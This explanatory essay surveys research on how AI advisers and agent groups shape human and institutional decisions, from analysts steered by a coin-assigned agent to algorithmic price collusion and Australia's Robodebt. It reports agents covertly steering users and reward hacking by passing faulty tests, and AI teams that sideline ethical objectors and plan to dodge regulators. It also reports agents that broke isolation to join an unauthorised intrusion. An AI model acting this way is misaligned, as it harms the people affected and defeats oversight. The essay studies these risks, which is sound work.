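| How to compare farms | Compare the change over time on farms that joined with the change on farms that did not | Compare the two groups' output directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that joined | All member farms |
| How to weight them | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |

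According to 新智元, any of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. If the advice mainly helped large farms, for example, an analyst who gave more weight to large producers would find a bigger gain than one who counted every farm equally, though neither would have made an error. The analysts then recommended extending the service, ending it, or trying a compromise such as a one-year trial.

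For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined the agent's "lean", the researchers' term for the option it would favour. The researchers also assigned a lean for the final recommendation. Instructions hidden from the analysts told the agent to make the best honest case for its lean. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, adds that the agent could not falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

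### From an 86% follow rate to a 72-point effect

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time (the follow rate). An agent with no influence would still have a follow rate of about 50%, because a coin flip matches a person's own preference about half the time.

Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore measured the effect by taking one option, A, and comparing how often analysts chose it under each lean:

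effect = share choosing A when the agent leans toward A − share choosing A when it leans toward B

If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time in both cases, 86% of them choose A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose A when it favours B. The difference is 72 percentage points. With a fair coin, the general relationship is:

effect = (2 × follow rate) − 100%

In 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would take whichever side the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would make the same choice regardless of the agent's advice, and the coin would match that choice about 14 times. Adding 72 and 14 gives the 86 decisions that agree with the agent. This assumes that nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it.

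The effect was so large that chance is very unlikely to explain it, even with only 50 people. But it could partly reflect indifference. If two options are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests.

Analysts who had already taken a side are a better test because they were less likely to be indifferent. KIberblick reports that 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed with them. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that this was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed. A coin flip determined which argument each analyst heard. Some of those who switched may have sensibly changed their minds after hearing a good argument, but the opposite result would have given many of them an equally good reason to keep their original position.

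KIberblick also reports that the agent stated its view first in 77% of decisions, so the result on switching comes from a minority of them. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The article compares this with anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first figure or proposal people hear shapes their later judgement.

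### The effect on the final recommendation

The lean assigned for the final recommendation had a weaker effect. It moved the analysts' recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5% before they call a result statistically significant. Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

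Herdağdelen and colleagues also checked whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as ending the service after finding a large gain. The estimated effect was 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so the evidence for it is weak.

The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices. An analyst who accepts the agent's way of measuring productivity, for example, can weigh the resulting estimate independently and still reach a conclusion that a coin flip largely determined. Using only the four leans that the coin flips had assigned for those choices, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

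If an institution's only human check were a manager approving the analyst's final recommendation, the manager would be reviewing the step on which the agent had the least direct influence.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Herdağdelen and colleagues report that the analysts could usually recall afterwards what they had decided, and that more than half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and analysts who always followed its lean were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

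The 15% figure does not show that the rest were hiding anything. People asked why they chose yield per hectare will naturally talk about its merits, just as a doctor explaining a treatment usually gives the medical reasons, not the name of the colleague who suggested it. But a board that read these explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. Turner draws a similar lesson for workplaces that ask staff to declare how much they relied on AI, since the answers may not reveal how much influence it had.

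People also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property details with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

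### Whether it was sensible to follow the agent

Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that 55% of their analyses (about six of the eleven) had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent (about three of the fifty). The analysts without AI took a median of 90 minutes, while those with it took 65.

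Analysts therefore had good reason to trust the agent, at least on technical matters. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the group without AI was very small and, according to 新智元, had chosen to work that way. Analysts who make that choice may differ from the rest in skill or habits.

Even if the benefit was as large as it looks, it does not show that the analysts were right to follow the agent on the four choices. Whether a cooperative should care more about output per hectare or output relative to costs depends on what its members want, and skill at writing correct code gives the agent no special authority on that question. The analysts may have trusted the agent on these choices because it was good at coding, even though a coin flip had determined its position.

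IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a sample of 50 is too small to detect any but large differences. The findings about experts in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) are more encouraging. Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science did a company's hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

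The two findings are compatible. Experts know how to look for errors, and the hiring test contained errors. In the cooperative's analysis, both options were defensible, so an expert could check every line of code, find nothing wrong and still adopt the agent's preference.

### Limits of the trial

The client was fictional, so no farmer would lose a service because of a bad recommendation. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, which probably made them more open to suggestion than an agricultural economist would have been. KIberblick notes that nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They also did only one task, and the data were synthetic.

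Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan for analysing the results, meaning they published it, only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration makes it harder for researchers to choose the most striking comparisons afterwards, and registering late weakens that safeguard somewhat. The effect on the analytical choices is too large for late registration to plausibly explain, but the less certain results, such as the effect on the final recommendation, depend more on the safeguard.

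A bigger limit is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, and people might then follow it less. But it would still have preferences. Without an assigned side, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. The researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. These ideas are promising, but the trial did not compare them with the one-sided agent.

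### Why the judge resisted and the analysts did not

The judge in Wisconsin and the analysts differed in several ways, so no single explanation is certain, but their prior views may have mattered. The judge had a settled way of handling such cases, while many of the analysts had probably never thought about how to measure a farm's productivity. The Dutch police officers fit this explanation, since they followed the advice mainly when it agreed with a view they already held.

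The advice was also very different. A risk score is a number presented alongside other evidence, whereas the agent wrote the code, gave reasons and could respond to doubts. Rejecting the agent's suggestion would also have taken more effort, because the analyst would have had to work out an alternative and explain it to the agent.

Finally, the studies measured different things. In the Wisconsin trial, judges with and without a score could make the same decision because the score added no new information. In the Anthropic trial, a coin flip determined the content of the advice, so it often differed from what the analyst would otherwise have done. A trial that randomly raised or lowered real defendants' risk scores would be more comparable to the Anthropic trial, but it would be unethical.

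### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in the Anthropic trial favoured options that a careful analyst could defend. People might resist more if an adviser pushed them toward something bad. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment on this question by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026.

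The 233 participants considered everyday problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. The first was neutral, the second secretly promoted a worse option, and the third did the same using established influence techniques.

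The advisers with a hidden aim shifted people's preferences toward the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 98% said the neutral adviser was helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser that simply promoted a worse option and 79% for the one that also used influence techniques.

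Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor check on an office's AI system. The low stakes limit how far the result applies to official decisions, because participants in an experiment do not have to pay for a disappointing fitness tracker. But the result does show that people can move toward a worse option, not only between two good ones.

### Political persuasion by chatbots

Political opinions should be harder to shift than a choice between statistical methods, because many people have held them for years. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could shift such opinions. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and used 19 models to discuss 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

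The models could change people's views, and how developers prepared them mattered more than their size. Hackenburg and colleagues report that extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. These percentages are relative increases, not the share of people who changed their minds. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect. According to the University of Oxford (2025), developers can train even very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. A campaign group or a government could therefore produce a persuasive chatbot without controlling a leading AI company.

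Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* highlights that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that the best arguments will persuade people. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, the agent had large effects while following instructions to be honest.

Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report a related experiment with more than 2,000 people on the 2024 US presidential candidates. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Donald Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. This figure is not directly comparable with the 72-point effect on analysts, which measures people's choices between two options. The 3.9 points are an average change in attitude, and most of these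 voters could move that much and still vote for Trump.

Even so, the contrast fits the experiments with police and analysts, which suggest that advice has more influence on questions where people have no firm view. An AI system might do little to change a minister's mind about whether the state should help with rent, but have much more influence on how the ministry defines a household or counts irregular income. As the Dutch student grants agency found, such technical choices can affect every case.

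### Evidence from ordinary use

The advice that researchers design for experiments may be unusual in practice. *Who's in Charge?*, the study by Anthropic and academic researchers mentioned in the previous section, looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated system searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or prompt actions that conflict with the user's values.

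Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Potentially disempowering conversations became more frequent over the period studied, and users rated them higher than other conversations. The researchers measured the potential for harm from the text alone, so they could not tell whether a person later acted on the advice or regretted it.

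The low rate does not conflict with the high follow rate among analysts, because the two studies measured different things. An analyst who adopts a defensible statistical method has not lost touch with reality or betrayed any personal values. The automated system would probably classify such a conversation as entirely healthy, even though the agent had made the decision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is closer to the analysts' situation. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

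The 70% figure is better evidence of who states the plan than of whose preferences shape it. The judgment-call trial gives reason to be cautious about concluding from it that people remain in charge of the most important choices. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" shortly after the agent has argued for it, a classifier that reads the transcript could reasonably credit the decision to the analyst, even if the analyst would have typed the opposite after hearing the opposite argument. Only an experiment that changes the agent's advice can reveal that influence.

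### From single decisions to institutions

All this evidence concerns individuals, but an institution can weaken or strengthen an adviser's influence over its staff. The cooperative's board might have asked why the analyst measured yield per hectare, and a second analyst might have repeated the work with a different method. But in a benefits office where managers expect each official to clear forty files a day, officials have little time to think about alternatives, and the follow rate could be even higher than in the trial.

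The coin flips also spread the agent's influence evenly, since about half of the analysts heard the case for each option. An ordinary agent would usually favor the same option for everyone, so its influence would not average out across many offices.

The analysts also worked with the agent for only about an hour, while an official might use one every day for ten years. Officials could learn where the agent tends to go wrong and become more sceptical, as Dutch civil servants may have done after the benefits scandal. They could also lose the skills they need to disagree with it. A single session cannot show which of these is more likely.

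A government could test some of this by introducing an AI system in 40 randomly chosen benefits offices and comparing them with 40 others for several years. Researchers could track how many claims each office refused, how often claimants won their appeals and who proposed changes to the rules. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible.

The experiment would still have trouble measuring effects that spread between institutions. A randomised comparison works best when the treatment of one group does not affect the other. If landlords and banks trained their own software on the first 40 offices' decisions and then used it across the country, claimants at the other 40 offices would be affected too. The two groups might then look alike because the system had changed both. To study that kind of influence, researchers have to observe how the automated systems respond to one another.

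## What AI agents do when they interact with one another

Researchers can study how automated systems affect one another by putting many copies of an AI model in a group, giving them a reason to coordinate, and recording what happens. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used this method to test whether AI agents form conventions, which are arbitrary, unwritten patterns of behaviour that a group shares. Shaking hands is a human example. Nobody had to order it, because each person only needed to match the people they met.

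### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to choose the same name as a partner without discussing it first. The main version worked as follows:

1. A program picked two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent saw a record of its last five turns, including both players' choices and its own score.
3. Each agent chose one of ten letters, which it saw in a random order.
4. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
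5. The program picked another pair.

Ashery and colleagues asked each agent to maximise its own score, did not mention that it belonged to a group, and did not reward the group for agreeing. The groups still settled on a single letter that every agent used. The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and three of them reached this point within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

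In a version with only two letters, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model kept a letter that had just produced a match about 99% of the time and switched after a mismatch about 97% of the time. Once one letter is slightly more common, agents that use it match more often and keep it, while agents that use other letters lose points and switch. The lead grows until only one letter remains.

### Collective bias

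Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters should each have won about equally often. The favourites differed from model to model. Ordinary preferences for certain letters explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them started with A, and the groups always settled on A.

But groups also favoured one option when their members started out neutral. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M were about equally likely to start with either, yet by their third turn they chose M about 56% of the time. The shift came from how they responded to mismatches with their partners. An agent that played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q while its next partner played M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this difference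 pushed whole groups toward M.

A developer who asked a single agent to pick a letter would find no bias, so Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should test AI systems in groups as well as alone. The bias still comes from how each agent reacts to its history, so a developer could test for it by giving single agents many invented histories. That is practical with two letters and a few turns, but an agent that has dealt with thousands of customers could have too many possible histories to test.

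### Overturning a convention

Once a group of agents had settled on a letter, they kept using it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it would take to get the rest to switch. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough.

The number of committed AI agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. About one in a group of 48 could overturn a weak convention among Llama 3 agents, while Llama 2 agents gave up a strong one only when committed opponents made up about two-thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter without any committed opponents. Someone who wanted to change how a population of agents behaves might therefore need very few agents of their own, but would have to test that particular model to find out how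 many.

These thresholds come from old models making a choice with nothing at stake. The agents in each group were also copies of the same model, while a bank and a landlord might use different ones.

Agents might develop a shared meaning for a word that has real consequences for people. Suppose that agents handling benefit claims, tenancies and loans exchange messages about people's earnings, and come to use "unstable" for anyone whose pay varies by more than a fifth. None of their owners would have chosen that threshold, but it could affect who gets a flat. Nobody has shown that agents do this, though the naming game suggests that they could without being told to agree.

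Agents can also take on distinct roles that nobody assigned them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* cites an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which this happened among agents that started out identical.

### Pricing algorithms that avoid competing

Companies that agree to keep prices high usually break competition law. But sellers can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, if each one expects its rivals to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law restricts it much less.

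Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple software could learn tacit collusion by trial and error. They put two pricing algorithms in a simulated market where each sold a similar product. In every period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the period before. It kept an estimate of how profitable each price would be in each situation, and updated the estimate after every choice:

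new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The number α determines how much weight new experience gets, and δ determines how much future profit matters. This method is called Q-learning. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

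Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale from competition to full collusion:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0% means the sellers compete fully, and 100% means they earn as much as a single company that owned both would. The algorithms reached 70% to 90%. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

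Experiments by Calvano and colleagues are good evidence that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high, rather than the algorithms' failure to learn how to compete. In some runs, they removed the algorithms' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut. In others, they had the algorithms give little weight to future profit. Profits fell close to the competitive level in both cases.

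The experiment was less convincing as a forecast because the algorithms learned slowly. At typical settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to stabilize. If prices changed every hour, that would take 97 years, although the algorithms began to raise prices much earlier.

### Language models that fear a price war

Language models avoid this delay because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same kind of market for just 300 periods. In each period, every agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer.

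When Fish and colleagues had AI agents set prices, the prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They told some agents repeatedly to protect profit, and told others that lower prices usually bring more sales. Both sets of instructions led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily write either set without any thought of colluding.

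Many of the agents' notes mentioned the danger of a price war, which suggested a reason for their pricing. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran them again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Researchers could not run this test on human managers, because people cannot forget what they were thinking and make the same decision afresh.

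Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment with GPT-4, but in an August 2026 version of the paper they report that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. They add that several airlines have begun to use generative AI in pricing. A regulator could ban instructions to collude but could hardly stop a company from telling its software to pursue profit.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because no public record showed which stations used it, the researchers looked for stations where at least two signs of automated pricing appeared within four weeks, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. About 20% of stations fitted this pattern, and most of the changes happened around the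 time the software became available.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15%. For example, a station that had kept 8 cents per litre would keep about 9. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted the software, compared with areas where none did.

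The pattern of increases is more informative than their size. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, notes that where two companies competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. If the software had only improved at predicting demand, a single adopter should have gained too. Clark and Ershov also report that in areas where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Immediate matching leaves a station with little to gain from cutting its price.

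This is the best evidence that interacting software has made people worse off without any known agreement between its owners, but the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software. Stations that adopt it may also differ from the rest, although the researchers tried to correct for this by using brand-level decisions. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier's design might explain the high prices better than anything the algorithms learned from each other. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 US lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 over a similar concern, in which the plaintiffs claimed that landlords had used RealPage's software to coordinate on higher rents.

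Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices. This allowed the researchers to find the pattern, but it also makes it easy for pricing software to monitor rivals. Motorists might eventually use their own AI agents to find cheaper petrol, and Mukherjee and Chang think these agents could either reduce or worsen tacit collusion.

### How cheating spreads

AI agents can also affect one another by sharing their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents respond when they see another agent reward hack, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid tested 20,111 agents based on six leading models across 17 experiments, although most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

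Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions banned code written just to pass a test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent would submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one would write code that produced the wrong answer.

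Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Vaid varied what the agents could see, with these results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
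| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that the timing of a warning is important, since warnings worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterwards.

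In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated, although the record was still empty and nobody had planted an example of cheating. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence. The sentence was true and did not withdraw the ban on cheating, but many agents apparently took it as permission.

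Honest code always failed, so agents may also have copied a colleague's cheat because it was the only working example they had. This would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. It also limits how far the results apply, since most real tasks can be done honestly.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

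The cheating did not always last. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests training can prevent the problem, at least on this task. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

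In an office, the automated check on an agent's work might be whether it met a target. If a benefits agency's software counted a claim as finished once its file was closed, an agent might close difficult files early, and the agency's records would show those closures as successes. Other agents that used the records as examples could then learn to do the same. This resembles Christiano's concern about measurable targets, except that the bad practice would spread from one agent to another.

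### Companies made of AI agents

Vaid's agents did the same job side by side, but many companies want AI agents to divide up a larger task, as human staff do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, compared such teams with single agents based on the same model.

In ten of the 12 tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns were all AI agents. They emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Each scenario came from a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so an unethical solution was available and profitable. In the other two tasks, a team of software agents built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

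Another AI model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics grade measured how well the proposals followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics.

One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from lending. In a shorter account for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because this would be predatory, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and included plans to reduce attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics,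 while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, so refusals could have exaggerated the gap in ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

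Judging from the transcripts, there seem to be two reasons. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent considered. An agent asked only for financial projections did not consider who would be taking out the loans, whereas an agent that had to write the whole proposal always did. Second, objections did not spread from one agent to another. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and, without being told to, stopped including those agents in later messages. In a software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan that promoted misinformation, even though it had designed a more balanced system itself.

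These failures are familiar from human organisations, where staff often assume that ethics is another department's job. They show why adding more AI reviewers may not make a system safer. A reviewer that only runs the existing tests leads managers to think that someone has checked the work.

The drop in ethics scores from single agents to teams varied by model. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but it did not shrink in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent drop, though in one case this was partly because single agents also scored poorly. Changing the size and structure of the consultancy had little effect. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than how the team is organised, but a developer still has to test the team, because good behaviour by a single agent did not reliably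 carry over.

The tasks also forced the AI teams to choose between profit and ethics. A team designing a bus timetable may never face that choice, so the results do not show how often AI teams would behave badly in ordinary work.

### Agents outside experiments

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared in 2026. It is hard to tell whether its agents are forming a community, because observers dispute how much of the activity people had prompted. An agent that announces a new rule for the site may be responding to other agents, following its owner's instructions or imitating the many human forums in its training data, and the post alone does not show which. Researchers would need to see the owners' instructions, or compare agents that could read each other's posts with similar agents that could not. The experiments by Vaid and by Ashery and colleagues could rule out most of these explanations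 because the researchers wrote the agents' instructions themselves.

A more serious case occurred during OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026, according to Törnberg, AI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated, divided up work and joined in an unauthorised intrusion into another organisation's systems. In Ostrom's terms, the agents' working rules differed from the official ones. Törnberg uses the case to argue that designers need to study how agents' informal practices interact with formal rules, because formal rules alone do not determine what a group of agents will do.

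The case is more worrying than the simulations because it affected a real organisation. But one incident cannot show how often groups of agents develop aims of their own, or whether a small change to the test would have prevented it.

### From agents' habits to rules for people

The German petrol stations are the closest example of agents' habits governing people. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the software keeps to a norm of high prices and punishes sellers that break it, and motorists pay those prices without having a say. In Ostrom's terms, this norm would be an operational rule. Nothing suggests that the software influences the deeper rules, such as who may open a petrol station or what counts as unfair competition.

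People can also still correct the problem, although not easily. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a company does not break competition law by independently adopting pricing software. An authority that sees prices rise may therefore have no grounds to act. They suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag any that punishes price cuts. A legislature could also change the law. Critch's story of automated companies, by contrast, depends on governments having lost that power in practice.

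Most of the other agents had no direct power over anyone. For example, a bank would have to accept the AI consultancy's proposal before any customer received a bad loan. How much this protects customers depends on the bank's managers. If they follow advice as readily as the analysts did in Anthropic's trial, they could adopt a policy that a group of agents reached by ignoring objections, and might never learn that any agent had objected.

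*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* argues that no true society of AI agents exists yet. Its members would need shared rules, their own objectives, the ability to act independently, and lasting interaction on a large scale. The AI consultancy does not qualify, because all its agents work toward one goal. This is a useful caution against treating a few simulations as the beginnings of a machine civilisation, but it offers little reassurance about harm to people, because a few agents can do harm without forming a society, as when petrol prices rise in a town with two stations.

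Agents' conventions gain authority over people only when an institution acts on them. For example, two agents might describe a claimant's income as "unstable" in a message. If a benefits office treats that word as grounds for refusal, the claimant's family could lose its home. Whether that happens depends on how much governments let software decide and on whether claimants can have a person review the decision.

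## Governments that already use automated decisions

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it thought it had overpaid in benefits and demand repayment. The system did simple arithmetic and would hardly count as AI today, but it decided whether people owed money, usually without an official examining the case, and repeated the same mistake for more than four years. A public inquiry and two court settlements have since made it one of the best-documented failures of automated government.

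### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had less detailed records, which usually showed only what an employer had paid someone over a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, explains how the system combined the two kinds of record:

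1. It took a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that their report was correct.
5. If the person did not provide enough evidence, it treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment.

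Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then leaves her job to study and claims a student benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights on the benefit. But she earned A$26,000 over the whole year, so the system calculates:

average income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

Robodebt then treats her as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was studying. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400, it calculates an overpayment of A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in all, although she owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$4,290.

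Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that Robodebt was unlawful. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation that the system spread six months of her full-time wages across a year in which she had also been a student. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. Whiteford found that, among people on benefits who had any earnings, no more than about 10% earned a stable amount throughout the year, and under 3% of those on youth payments did.

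Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that they did so seldom, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence. They had also examined files and asked employers for information. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how people under Robodebt had to disprove the government's figure themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Someone who had moved house and never saw the government's letter could receive a debt by default.

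The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

### Why officials did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the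 Federal Court of Australia quotes the inquiry's finding that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that his conduct was not corrupt.

Officials had another chance to stop the scheme after a pilot. According to the extracts that Self Employed Australia published, the pilot's results implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. But managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and it was doing well by those measures. Christiano's worry about measurable targets fits this case closely, because the savings included money that people did not owe.

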